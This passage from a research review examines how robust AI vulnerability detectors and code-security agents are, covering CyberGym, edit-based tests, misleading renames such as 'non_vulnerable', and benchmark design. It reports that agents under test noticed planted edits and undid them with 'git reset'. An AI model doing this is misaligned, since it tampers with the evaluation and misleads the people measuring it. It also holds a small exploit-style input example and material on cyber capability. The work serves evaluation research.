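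Still, the result shows that testing single changes isn't enough. Each of those 18 combinations on HumanEval did more damage than any single change, at any level, that altered the text by the same amount or less. The most useful tests mostly combined two or three changes.

The search itself made less difference on code. TESTNAV was clearly better than testing combinations at random, but on HumanEval two simpler searches found the best combinations slightly sooner on average. The experiments used CodeGen-2B-mono, a small model from 2022, and none of the tasks concerned security.

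As with ReCode's similarity scores, closeness to the original text doesn't show that a change is valid. To use this method on vulnerability detectors, a tester would first have to discard every combination that removed the flaw, then compare the rest.

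## Testing agents that search whole codebases

Most of the tests described so far give the model the relevant code, but an agent has to find it first. Program B, for example, reads a signed length from a packet and passes it to `read_name`. An agent would get the whole project and answer with a file containing the header the program expects, followed by the bytes `FF FF FF FF`, which the program reads as −1. The agent can fail without misjudging `read_name` if it doesn't open the right file, gets the header wrong, or runs out of money.

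### CyberGym's task and scoring

Wang and colleagues built CyberGym from flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found. It has 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, mostly in C and C++. The median codebase has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines. In the standard task, the agent gets the unpatched code, a program built from it, and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long. It submits an input, sees whether the program crashed, and can try again.

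One of the published runs shows how much the agent relies on that feedback. The flaw was in code that reads MNG image files, and triggering it required a file with one section shorter than five bytes. The agent searched for the function named in the description, found a sample MNG file in the project and built a malformed copy. That copy didn't crash the program, so the agent added a zero byte, and the new version crashed it.

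An input scores only if it crashes the unpatched version and not the patched one, so an agent gains nothing by reporting flaws everywhere. But an agent that finds a real flaw other than the patched one also scores zero, since its input crashes both versions. Wang's team recorded 759 crashes of patched versions, and a few of them revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The benchmark has four levels. At level 0 the agent gets only the code. Level 1 is the standard task, level 2 adds the list of functions that were running when the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch.

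Scores on CyberGym's level 1 have risen fast. In 2025 the best model without extended reasoning solved 17.9% of the tasks. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The security company depthfirst writes in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies now claim more than 90%, and that some of the remaining failures come from limits in the harness or from descriptions that don't match the patch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists four tests of cyber capability, but not CyberGym. A nearly solved benchmark is poor for ranking agents but could be good for testing robustness, because chance has little effect on the baseline score of an agent that almost always succeeds on the original code.

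### Edits taken from real commits

Zhu and colleagues used CyberGym at level 0 to run the most direct test so far of whether an agent still finds a flaw after the code is rearranged. They took projects in which an agent had found the known flaw and gave it earlier and later versions, after replaying a proof-of-concept input to confirm that each version still had the flaw. Whether the agent found the flaw often changed from one version to the next, as in the Mongoose example.

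Some of those changes may be due to chance. Their chart shows only one result per version, and in later tests the same agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, succeeded in 63.3% of its runs on unchanged code. If every task had a 63.3% chance of success, two runs on identical code would give different results 46% of the time. The real figure is lower because tasks differ in difficulty, but a single change in result between neighbouring versions is still weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

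The controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. The team took 2,047 C and C++ commits from a public dataset and had a language model describe up to three edits in each, such as moving repeated clean-up code into a helper. They grouped similar descriptions, merged overlapping groups by hand and removed superficial edits such as renaming variables. This left 48 kinds of edit: 25 that change the code's structure, 15 meant to make it more robust and 8 meant to make it faster. They tested the 21 most common, which cover 84% of the commits.

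A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then applied each kind of edit to each project. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the edited project and ran its tests. They had fuzzed the original program for 48 hours, and they ran the edited version on the resulting inputs to compare the outputs. Finally, they replayed the proof-of-concept input to check that the flaw was still there. Together, these checks provide about as much evidence of equivalence as is possible without a proof.

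The agents worked with a budget of $2 or 100 steps and had three runs at each version. Seven models in three harnesses made up nine combinations, of which the table shows five:

| Model and harness | Original code | Average over 21 edits | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% | 40% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | 48% | about 22% | 55% |
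| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Code | 30.0% | 16.7% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek Harness | 20.0% | 11.5% | 43% |
| Average of all nine | 32.8% | 19.1% | 40% |

Six older, synthetic changes, such as deleting comments and inserting dead code, lowered the average only to 26.9%, although renaming identifiers and turning loops into recursion lowered it as much as many of the natural edits did. The synthetic changes were also easier to recover from. When GPT-5.6 Sol knew which change had been made and had $8 to spend on rewriting the code before searching it, its success rate rose by 25.9 points on the synthetic changes and by 3.5 on the natural ones. Three edits that each left its success rate at 33% to 37% lowered it to 20% when combined.

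These are natural kinds of edit, but often on an unnatural scale. The examples came from commits to single files. Across a whole project, extracting shared logic changed a median of 1,878 lines, and renaming functions while keeping the old names as aliases changed 7,215 lines in about 100 files. Few programmers would change that much at once. However, size doesn't explain the damage, since the most harmful edit, which replaces C-style memory management with objects that free their own memory, changed a median of only 368 lines.

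The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the nine combinations as the sample. It therefore shows that the drop was consistent across agents on these tasks, but not how much it would vary with other tasks. The study seems to have used only 10 to 20 tasks. Most of the main success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, as ten tasks with three runs each would give, and the table of edit sizes covers at most 18 codebases.

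### Harness, budget and chance

In the table, GPT-6 Sol's success rate on the original code varies by 33 points between harnesses. The edits lower that rate by 21 points in the model's best harness and by 8.5 points in its worst. A paper that named only the model would omit the harness, which has a larger effect than the edits.

The choice of harness can also matter when overall success rates are similar. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GPT-4.1, in four harnesses and got similar success rates, but the four together solved nearly twice as many tasks as the best one alone. An edit could therefore affect the tasks that one harness solves without affecting those that another solves.

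*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* shows the same thing for agents that repair ordinary bugs. It tested four models in two harnesses on 54 tasks from two benchmarks, applying three randomly chosen transformations at a time. The share of bugs fixed fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was significant in 6 of 16 configurations. The models' robustness rankings differed between the harnesses. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust in one and the most fragile in the other. Agents also spent up to 23% more on tokens (the units of text that models read and write), even where they fixed about as many bugs.

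A budget in dollars buys different amounts of work from different models. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests agents on finding and patching flaws, listed GPT-6 Sol at 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon at 77.9% in November, with costs of $1.34 and $5.11 per test. A $2 cap would cut Gemini 4 Argon short on a typical task but barely affect GPT-6 Sol. Step limits have a similar effect. On ExploitBench, where an agent has to turn a browser flaw into a full attack, OpenAI found that the gap between two of its models narrowed when it raised the limit from 300 turns to 600.

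Zhu and colleagues varied the budget from $1 to $8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, using six of the most damaging edits. The success rate stopped rising at $2 on the original code, but on the edited code it rose until $4 and then levelled off at about 42%. The gap between original and edited code shrank from about 34 percentage points at $2 to about 20 at $8, so the larger budget closed roughly two fifths of it. Setting the model to reason harder didn't help much. With a $2 budget, it did slightly worse on the original code at maximum effort than at high effort, because the extra reasoning used up the budget.

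They also repeated the runs up to nine times, and the gap stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points whether they averaged one run or nine. Lucky runs are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but every run used the same few tasks, so the gap might be different on others.

More tasks cost a lot more money. Zhu and colleagues estimate that testing one model in one harness under all 21 edits would take about $24,000 in model fees. They describe this as the cost for all tasks, but the arithmetic fits the 186 projects that they had shortlisted from CyberGym:

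```
186 tasks  × 22 versions × 3 runs × $2 =  $24,552
1,507 tasks × 22 versions × 3 runs × $2 = $198,924
```

The 22 versions are the original codebase and the 21 edited ones. Testing a function-level detector with the same number of versions and runs would take one short model call per run, instead of up to 100 steps. The estimate doesn't include the work of making and checking the edited codebases, although a team could do that once and reuse the codebases for every agent.

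### Tasks that an agent had already solved

For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had solved within 20 minutes at a high reasoning setting. This is a sensible way to save money, since an agent that never solves a task can't do worse after an edit. But it biases the results, because some of those successes were lucky, and on those tasks the agent will do worse on average when it tries again, even if the code is unchanged.

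Rerunning the agent on the original code removes this part of the bias. The tasks were chosen because the agent had already solved them, but it solved only 63.3% of them in fresh runs on the original code, partly because the settings differed. The edits lowered its success rate by 26.5 points from that 63.3% baseline, whereas a comparison with the initial 100% would have shown a drop of 63 points.

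Reruns can't remove a second kind of luck, which lies in how the code happened to be written. Suppose each of 100 projects could be written in two equivalent ways, one that the agent solves 80% of the time and one that it solves 20% of the time. Half of the originals are written in the easy way, and each edit switches a project to the other way. Over all 100 projects the edits do no harm on average, with 50% solved before and 50% after. Now keep only the projects that the agent solves in a first run:

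| Original version | Projects | Kept | Solved in a rerun | Solved after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the agent | 50 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Hard for the agent | 50 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 34 (68%) | 16 (32%) |

The tester would report a fall from 68% to 32%, and rerunning the test would not correct it. The agent in this example really is sensitive to how code is written, but the filter creates the false impression that edits mostly do harm.

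The remedy is to choose tasks without looking at whether an agent solved them. Zhu and colleagues did this in a smaller check, with eight tasks picked at random from the 186:

| Model and harness | Original code | Average over 21 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 66.7% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 20.8% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 8.3% | 2.6% |

The drop is as large as before, so the filter probably isn't its main cause. The other eight combinations in the main experiment also suggest this. They weren't used to choose the tasks, yet their average still fell from about 29% to 17%. The filter could still have affected their results, though, because agents tend to find some of the same tasks easy. The random check is also very small. Two tasks that went from always solved to never solved would account for 25 of the 30 points GPT-5.6 Sol lost, and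 Claude Opus 5's 8.3% is two successes in 24 runs.

### Misreading the code or searching longer

An agent's success rate could fall because it no longer recognises the flaw when it reads it, or because it takes longer to find it. The budget test suggests that longer search explains part of the drop, since extra money recovered some of the lost performance. A test by Zhu and colleagues also suggests this. The agent did better in four of five comparisons when they edited only functions on the path to the crash than when the edits could be anywhere. Edits far from the flaw shouldn't matter if the agent's only problem were recognising it.

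In 109 failed runs on six tasks, the agent ran out of budget only 20% of the time. In the other 80%, it wrote an input that triggered nothing and stopped as if it had finished, so a larger budget would not have helped. Failed runs also produced less text than successful ones, about 7,100 tokens compared with 8,700.

The instructions probably made this more common, because they forbade the agent to build or run the project, which the standard CyberGym task allows. The agent that found the MNG flaw would have failed under this rule, since its first file didn't work and it would not have found that out. Zhu and colleagues are interested in edits as a way to slow down attackers who scan public code, but a real attacker can run the program. So their results are better evidence about how well agents read code than about how much protection the edits would give.

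The edited task may also be harder than the original for any agent, because an edit can stop some inputs from triggering the flaw. Replaying one input proves only that this input still works. Suppose an edit made `read_name` reject lengths below −1,000. A length of −1 would still trigger the flaw, but more than two billion other lengths no longer would. Several of the 21 edits add checks or replace fixed buffers, which could have this effect. When the researchers read 63 of the edited versions closely, they found five that handled missing values differently. In one, a null name that used to crash the program now selected a default.

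The direction of the edits hardly mattered, which is the most puzzling result. When the team reversed four of them, for example by moving code from shared helpers back to the places that called them, success fell again. If helpers simply made code harder to search, removing them should have helped. Large machine-made edits of any kind may make a codebase harder to read, the selection effect described above may be responsible, or the models may partly remember the original code. Relevant to the last possibility, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 no significant difference between flaws disclosed before and after four models' training data ended. That comparison is no longer possible for a model like Claude Mythos 5.1, because every flaw in CyberGym was public by April 2025 and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the end of the model's knowledge.

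A tester could use CyberGym's levels to tell whether an agent struggles to find the relevant code or to understand it. The tester would run the original and edited versions at level 2, where the agent also gets the functions involved in the crash. If the performance gap between the versions disappeared, the edits had mainly made the flaw harder to find, but if it remained, the agent was having trouble understanding the code it was given. Zhu and colleagues leave the other levels for later work.

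Meanwhile, there is some indirect evidence from tasks that need less searching. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tested agents on 16 small Python security puzzles, each of which hides a secret string that the agent has to recover. They made 24 versions of each puzzle and used the known solution to check that every version could still be solved. Agents coped well with single changes:

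| Change to the puzzle | Average success |
|---|---|
| Renaming plus added comments | 96.1% |
| Added conditions that never apply | 95.1% |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Added loops, conditions, functions and comments | 64.0% |
| The same, plus renaming | 55.7% |
| A tool that encrypts strings and compresses the code | 28.4% |

Earlier models had solved these puzzles reliably, and some of the puzzles only require the agent to run a file, so high scores are expected. Still, agents that can run code and have little to search seem hard to distract with one harmless change. The small drops for bug repair also fit this, since a repair agent starts with a description of the problem.

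### Tools, instructions and observations

An agent reads more than code. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) kept each task's goal fixed and changed one of four other inputs: the user's request, the written procedures for the job, the notes from earlier work, or the description of a tool. Each change removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, which gives 12 combinations of input and change. The tasks were office work and software workflows, 25 from each of two benchmarks, and all ten models ran in Codex.

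Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Models with similar clean scores could differ a lot. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88 to 47, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84 to 80. A model's robustness on one benchmark also did not carry over to the other. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its score on one and 28.1% on the other. Many of the clean scores are multiples of 4, which suggests a single run of 25 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough.

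Only the irrelevant additions test robustness in the sense used here. If a tester removes a fact that the agent needs, the agent should ask for it instead of answering, and Xu and colleagues adjust the task so that it can. Incorrect information tests whether the agent checks what it reads. Both tests are useful, but a score that averages them with harmless additions mixes different abilities.

The finding most relevant to security work is that rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool, because the tool still ran and gave no error. CyberGym's agents learn whether their input crashed the program from an exit code, where zero means no crash. If the tool's description reversed this, an agent might discard an input that caused a crash and submit one that didn't.

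Tool output can vary as well. AgentNoiseBench, which Xu and colleagues cite, adds noise to tool results, and ReliabilityBench adds timeouts and outdated data. For a security agent, a harmless change would be listing files in a different order or changing the folder names in a crash report. Neither benchmark tests code security, so nobody yet knows how much such changes matter there.

### What function-level tests can still show

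An agent that has found `read_name` still has to detect that the check allows negative numbers. A function-level test measures that step, and can repeat it hundreds of times with the compute needed for one agent run. If a model stops detecting the flaw when `n` is renamed `len`, an agent that uses the model is likely to have the same trouble whenever it has to rely on reading the code. Function-level tests also help in trying out a catalogue, because a person can check a rewritten function far more easily than 1,878 changed lines.

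Tests on single functions can't predict how much an agent's performance will drop. An agent may recover from misreading the code by running the program, or it may never reach the edited function. Some of the edits that hurt agents most, such as moving part of the code to another file, can't be made within a single function. Models also rank differently from one harness to another, so a ranking measured without a harness is a poor guide to their ranking in either one.

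Agents can undo the changes that a test makes to a repository. In early trials for *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, agents often noticed the changes and restored the original code with `git reset`, so the researchers had to limit how many files some transformations could touch. Zhu and colleagues reset the modification times of the files they had edited so that the agent couldn't tell which ones they were.

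Unlike function-level tests with patched pairs, agent tests don't measure false reports on code without a vulnerability. Zhu and colleagues told every agent that the codebase contained a vulnerability, and it always did. A maintainer who runs an agent on a project without vulnerabilities needs to know how often it will report one anyway, and whether a harmless edit makes that more likely. depthfirst suggests counting false reports for each confirmed flaw. To do that for robustness, a tester would also have to run the agent on patched codebases, before and after each edit, at the same cost of $2 a run.

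## Why no common framework has formed

Researchers have pointed out the lack of a standard framework since at least 2023, when Ullah, Han and colleagues wrote in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* that NLP had standard frameworks for robustness testing and code security had none. They built SecLLMHolmes to fill the gap. Others have since reported related gaps. Meta (2025) wrote that the lack of a standardised benchmark had held back work on AI repair of bugs found by fuzzing, and released one. Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra (2026), in *VulnBench*, released a tool for comparing detectors because inconsistent implementations and data preparation had made fair comparison difficult. In November 2026, Jha, Anand and colleagues were still calling for a shared benchmark for the security of AI-assisted coding in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the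 Road to Secure Autonomy*.

There are six plausible explanations, and they have different kinds of support:

| Explanation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Different tasks need different oracles | Evidence |
| It costs a lot to check that a change is valid | Evidence |
| Researchers dispute the security labels | Evidence |
| Researchers work in separate fields | Evidence of the split, inference about its effect |
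| A new attack earns more credit than the use of a shared test | Inference |
| Models and tasks change faster than suites | Evidence of the change, inference about its effect |

For each of the six difficulties, the evidence shows at best that the difficulty exists. The claim that it prevented a standard from forming is an inference.

### Oracles, validity and labels

*SeCodePLT* (2024), a benchmark for code agents, compares eight earlier benchmarks and their oracles. Three use only static rules, one combines static rules with manual inspection, and one combines them with a language model as judge. Another relies only on a model judge, and the last two run the code. These methods differ too much for results from all eight to be put on one scale.

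The variety of oracles explains why code security has no single robustness score, but not why each task lacks a standard of its own. A framework can use several oracles and report a score for each, much as TextFlint covers 12 NLP tasks. Detection needs only one kind of oracle, a stored label, yet it also has no agreed robustness suite.

The work of checking validity is easier to document. Li and colleagues' experts needed about half an hour for each rewritten program, and Hort and colleagues rejected most of the published transformations they tried. But the amount of work is also a reason to share it. If twenty teams each spend 100 hours checking their own changes, they spend 2,000 hours on work that one team could do once for everybody. The work prevents a standard only if the team that does it gets too little in return, so this explanation depends partly on how researchers earn credit.

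Researchers also disagree about labels, as the conflicting audits of Devign showed. Norton and colleagues cite a study that found inappropriate evaluation methods in nine in ten papers on vulnerability detection. Testers can avoid disputed labels by narrowing the test. Ullah and colleagues wrote 48 small programs themselves, which limits the test to artificial code. CyberGym uses flaws with a working proof-of-concept input, and these are mostly memory errors.

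### Separate fields and the credit for new work

*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 papers from 2018 to August 2024 on attacks against code models and defences against them. Software engineering venues published 35.3% of the papers, AI venues (including the main NLP conferences) 16.2%, and security venues 14.7%. Another 11.8% appeared elsewhere, and 22.1% had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Many of the papers concern tasks other than security, such as summarising code, so these shares are only a rough guide to where research on robustness testing for code security is published.

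The same review shows that researchers share models and datasets despite the split. At least 24 of the 68 papers tested the model CodeBERT, and at least 12 used the dataset CodeSearchNet. Researchers in different fields adopted the same material when they could download it and use it straight away.

It's harder to find evidence about rewards. In the review, 40 of the 56 attack papers are about adversarial attacks, which change a model's input when somebody uses it. This is weak evidence that researchers get more credit for attacks than for shared tests, because Chen and colleagues included only papers with an approach such as an attack or a defence. They would have left out a paper that offered only a shared test. The count also reflects what researchers wrote, which may differ from what reviewers and employers valued.

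One plausible reason for the lack of a common framework is that researchers are much more likely to get a paper out of creating a framework than adopting someone else's. New benchmarks do get published, as VulnBench did in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. This explanation would also fit the series of announcements since 2023, each describing a new gap and a new framework, but it remains a guess about motives.

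Benchmarks can become outdated quickly. Models nearly solved CyberGym within about a year. SecLLMHolmes used real flaws from 2023 so that the models it tested could not have seen them in training, but this precaution does not work for models trained since then.

New tasks reduce a test suite's usefulness more than new models do. Maintainers can respond to new models by adding test cases and releasing a new version, but a catalogue of edits to single functions is of limited use for testing an agent that searches 1,000 files.

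### Frameworks that already exist

These explanations would be unnecessary if a common framework already existed, and several projects look like candidates. Besides SecLLMHolmes and VulnBench, there is CoV-Eval, which Mou, Deng and colleagues presented in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), and Meta's CyberSecEval series, now at version 4. A fair comparison has to include who else uses them:

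| Framework | Tasks | Perturbations | Validity check | Score | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecLLMHolmes | Detection, with an explanation | 13 kinds | Expert review | Right answers and explanations that the model loses | Public code, and a place in SeCodePLT's comparison |
| CoV-Eval | Completion, repair, detection, naming the flaw | None that keep the task the same | People and GPT-4o screen new tasks | Share of secure programs, F1, accuracy | Public code and data |
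| VulnBench | Detection | None described | None needed | F1 | Public code |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Secure coding, repair, attack requests, malware analysis and others | None designed for robustness | None for perturbations | A separate score for each task | An independent adaptation and outside critiques |

**SecLLMHolmes** comes closest to a robustness suite. Ullah and colleagues used it to test eight models along eight dimensions: agreement between repeated runs, sampling settings, prompts, quality of reasoning, types of flaw, difficulty of the code, robustness to changed code, and performance on real projects. Of the 228 code samples, they wrote 48 as vulnerable and patched pairs, took 30 from real projects, and made 150 by altering those 48.

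Seven of the 13 kinds of change are trivial, such as random names, extra white space and code that never runs. The other six are meant to mislead. One renames an unsafe function `non_vulnerable`, and another adds a C library function with a bad reputation but uses it safely. With the plainest prompt, renaming the function `non_vulnerable` changed 9 of CodeLlama 34B's 12 answers from right to wrong, but changed none of GPT-4's.

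The abstract reports that changed names and added library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for Google's PaLM2 and 17% for GPT-4. These figures don't match the detailed results. Under the six misleading changes, GPT-4 lost 18 right verdicts in 198 tests, or 9%, and 33 right explanations, or 17%, so the 17% in the abstract may refer to explanations. The two versions of PaLM2 lost 19% and 20% of verdicts, and 24% and 23% of explanations.

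The trivial changes caused GPT-4 to lose 12 correct verdicts in 252 tests, all with the same one of its three prompts. A paper that used only one prompt could have reported a loss of either 14% or zero.

These counts leave out answers that changed from wrong to right, and they don't subtract changes that would have happened by chance. In a separate test, Ullah and colleagues ran identical prompts ten times at temperature 0. GPT-4 found the same out-of-bounds write in 8 of 10 runs with one prompt and 2 of 10 with another. Since each kind of change applies to only 9 or 12 programs, a single chance flip moves a result by 8 to 11 percentage points. To serve as a standard, SecLLMHolmes would need many more programs, repeated runs, and some check of validity besides expert reading.

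**CoV-Eval** covers more tasks but doesn't test robustness. Mou and colleagues had GPT-4o write more complex versions of 54 code-completion tasks, for example by adding requirements. The new versions ask for different programs, so the right answer changes with the prompt. Three master's students still had to screen the new tasks with GPT-4o's help, because about 40% already contained protections, such as input validation, that would have revealed the answer.

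CoV-Eval's detection test also has the weakness that patched functions are meant to fix. It has 531 programs, of which 477 are vulnerable. Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B tied for the highest F1 among 20 models, at 94.64%. A detector that answers "vulnerable" every time gets exactly the same score:

```
precision = 477 / 531 = 89.83%
recall    = 477 / 477 = 100%
F1        = 2 × 0.8983 × 1 / (0.8983 + 1) = 94.64%
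```

GPT-4o's scores imply that it flagged 527 of the 531. Mou and colleagues conclude that most models identify vulnerable code effectively, but the test can't support that conclusion.

VulnBench, by Norton and colleagues, standardises part of the work that a robustness test needs. It compares five older detectors, including CodeBERT, on eight datasets of mostly C and C++ code. These detectors estimate the probability that a function is vulnerable and flag it if that probability is above a threshold. The paper reports that choosing a better threshold can raise F1 by up to 54%.

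The threshold also affects whether a verdict flips. If renaming a variable lowers a function's probability from 0.52 to 0.49, the verdict flips at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3. Two studies with different thresholds could therefore apply the same change to the same model and disagree about its robustness. VulnBench could prevent that, but someone would have to add perturbations, validity checks and current language models to it.

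**CyberSecEval** has the best-documented outside use of the four. Meta has applied version 4 to its own Llama 4 and to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Version 4 adds AutoPatchBench, which contains 136 C and C++ flaws found by fuzzers. Using one series for several years also shows trends. Hugging Face's *CyberSecEval 2* reports that the average rate at which models complied with requests for help in cyberattacks fell from 52% to 28% after the first version appeared in December 2023.

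Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation published in 2026, makes eight of the tests available in Inspect, an open-source program for evaluating models. It leaves out the repair test because it can't build a patched program and confirm that the patch works. Two of the eight tests together come fairly close to a perturbation, because one asks a model to write code from an instruction and the other asks it to complete existing code. Each has 1,916 samples. Five models passed 51% to 67% of a small subset of the first and 56% to 67% of the second, but the report doesn't match individual answers across the two tests, so it can't show flips.

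A static analyser scores the code in both tests, and Hariharan, Majid and colleagues found in *Rethinking CyberSecEval* that the main drawbacks of Meta's approach lie in this static analysis. CyberSecEval comes close to being a shared benchmark for AI and cybersecurity in general, but to measure robustness it would need paired inputs with the same right answer and a score for how often the model's answer changes within a pair.

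Code security has frameworks, and at least one is used outside the organisation that made it. But none combines a checked catalogue of harmless changes with a robustness score that others have agreed to report.

### The bound in image recognition

Image recognition shows what an agreed test can look like. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public ranking of image classifiers under attack. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. An attacker may change every colour value in an image, but none by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255:

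```
allowed changes = all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value i
robust accuracy = share of images classified correctly
                  under every allowed change
```

Researchers chose the limit so that any image within it should keep the same correct label. A single number therefore defines the allowed changes and stands in for a check that the label is still correct. A computer can tell whether an attacker has exceeded the limit by subtracting one image from the other.

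Nobody can try every allowed change to an image, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more failures. The best result in Croce and colleagues' early ranking was 66.56%. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 186 models then on RobustBench's four main lists, the best CIFAR-10 model under the same limit on changes had reached 75.28%.

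Croce and colleagues had to exclude models with random outputs and models designed so that attacks can't follow their gradients, which show how small input changes affect the output. Many commercial language models couldn't meet these conditions, because their answers vary between runs and their owners don't let outsiders compute gradients.

The bound also covers only tiny changes in colour, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resisting these is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Bunzel criticises papers in the field for reporting a robust model's accuracy on clean images but rarely that of an ordinary model for comparison. A standard can make this omission routine, even though the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the list.

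Even with a bound, researchers' tests can differ. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on image classifiers under the same computing budget. Each attack is scored by how close it comes to the best result any attack achieved, over a range of limits. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps arise partly from small details, such as how often the attack restarts. A developer who used the weaker version would think a model far more robust than it is.

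Cinà and colleagues also found that papers tested attacks on different models and scored them differently, and that some attacks got more computing time than others. Code security has similar problems. In April 2026, Inspect Evals corrected a scoring error that had recorded some results as zero when a judge model put its verdict inside a code block. The error was unrelated to the models' patches, but it lowered repair scores most visibly.

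NLP, the third case, has no robustness standard either, even though its tests often need only a label and people can check most changes by reading them. This suggests that simple oracles aren't enough to produce a standard, and it fits the idea that image recognition gained a lot from its bound. Three fields are too few to prove this, and image researchers also had a stable task and models that anyone could download.

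### What could replace the bound in code

The size of the edit is the obvious candidate for a common measure. Chen and colleagues list several ways that earlier papers measured it, including the share of tokens (the names, numbers and symbols that make up the code) and the share of variables that an attacker changes.

Neither a limit on changed tokens nor a limit on renamed variables works for security. In `read_name`, renaming `n` changes four tokens and leaves the flaw in place. The patch removes the flaw by adding four tokens, `n < 0 ||`. Making `n` unsigned also removes it and changes only one token. Any token limit that allows the renaming therefore also allows both fixes. A limit on renamed variables allows them too, since neither fix renames any.

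Robustness tests for image models can limit the distance between an original image and its altered version, because two images that are close together usually show the same thing. Two programs with nearly identical text can behave differently, so a substitute for this limit has to be based on how an edit changes the program's behavior.

One possibility is a list of edits, each proven to preserve the code's behaviour and its flaw under stated conditions, and a limit on how many an attacker may combine. With a limit of two, the allowed versions of `read_name` would include one that renames a variable and moves the copy into a helper function. They wouldn't include the patched version, because no sequence of listed edits produces it.

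The number of edits is a cruder measure than a distance between images, because adding a blank line and restructuring a whole file could each count as one edit. Testers would also have to search for the worst combination of edits, because there would be too many to try them all. As with AutoAttack, their result would be an upper limit on robustness.

For flaws with a proof-of-concept input, testers could also replay that input on every allowed version.

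Tests of ordinary variation may not need a bound. RobustBench has separate leaderboards for common corruptions, which are changes that can happen to images naturally. It averages results over a fixed set of corruption types and severities, without an attacker searching for the worst case. A fixed catalogue of common programming edits could work the same way once somebody had checked it. Agreeing on such a catalogue looks easier than agreeing on a bound for attackers.

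### A shared benchmark or a free choice of tests

Jha and colleagues argue for a shared benchmark after reviewing 142 studies of "vibe coding", in which people describe software in ordinary language and AI writes it. They found that researchers used different terms, threat assumptions and evaluation methods. Some reported attack success rates, while others counted vulnerabilities or measured compliance with security rules, so readers could hardly compare the results.

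The proposed benchmark would change as models and agents do. It would use realistic software projects, cover both accidents and deliberate attacks, and repeat its tests across model versions. It would also report separate results for each level of autonomy, because a defence that works when a person approves every suggestion may fail when an agent works alone. The proposal covers far more than robustness to harmless edits, but that robustness also needs some common tests, because without them nobody can tell whether a new model is more robust than the last one.

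Jha and colleagues class this as engineering work with known methods, whereas they think most of the other ten challenges they list need at least some fundamental research. Their view seems right for version numbers, common scores and repeated runs. It seems too optimistic for checking whether a subtle flaw has survived a large rewrite, because the known methods for that are slow or cover only some kinds of flaw.

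Letting each research team choose its own tests also has advantages. A company that scans its own code and a project that accepts code from strangers face different threats. Developers can train their models on a published list of code changes, and Risse and Böhme found that the gains from such training didn't carry over to other changes. A standard adopted in 2023 would probably have consisted of edits to single functions and might have drawn attention away from the project-wide edits that Zhu and colleagues later found very damaging to agents.

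Attacks tailored to one defence are especially hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues write that such attacks take a lot of time, which is partly why they restrict the models on their lists.

Money is another obstacle. Inspect Evals estimated that a full run of its eight tests would cost about $29 to $213 per model, and still used only 183 of the 7,883 samples to stay within its budget. Zhu and colleagues estimate a cost of roughly $24,000 for one agent. Few university groups could afford to report a score at that price if a framework required it.

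These arguments are better reasons for adding tests than for having no common ones. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model on its attack leaderboards and also lets anyone submit another attack on a particular model. If that attack succeeds more often than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a separate column. Researchers in code security could likewise report results on a small common test alongside results from attacks suited to their own questions. A team that found a more damaging edit would then add its result to the shared record rather than start a separate one.

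## What a standard would have to specify

A shared record is useful only if every team that adds a result states what it tested and how. The table lists eleven things a standard for code security would have to specify, the minimum it should require for each, and the mistake each requirement prevents.

| Item | Minimum requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task and unit of code | The question the model has to answer, with all the code it needs to answer it | Marking a model wrong because it couldn't see the callers |
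| System tested | Model version, provider, prompt, settings, harness, tools and budget | Crediting the model with the effect of its harness |
| Catalogue | A version number, and the code, settings, seed, order and extent of every perturbation | Comparing two different edits that both go by the name "renaming" |
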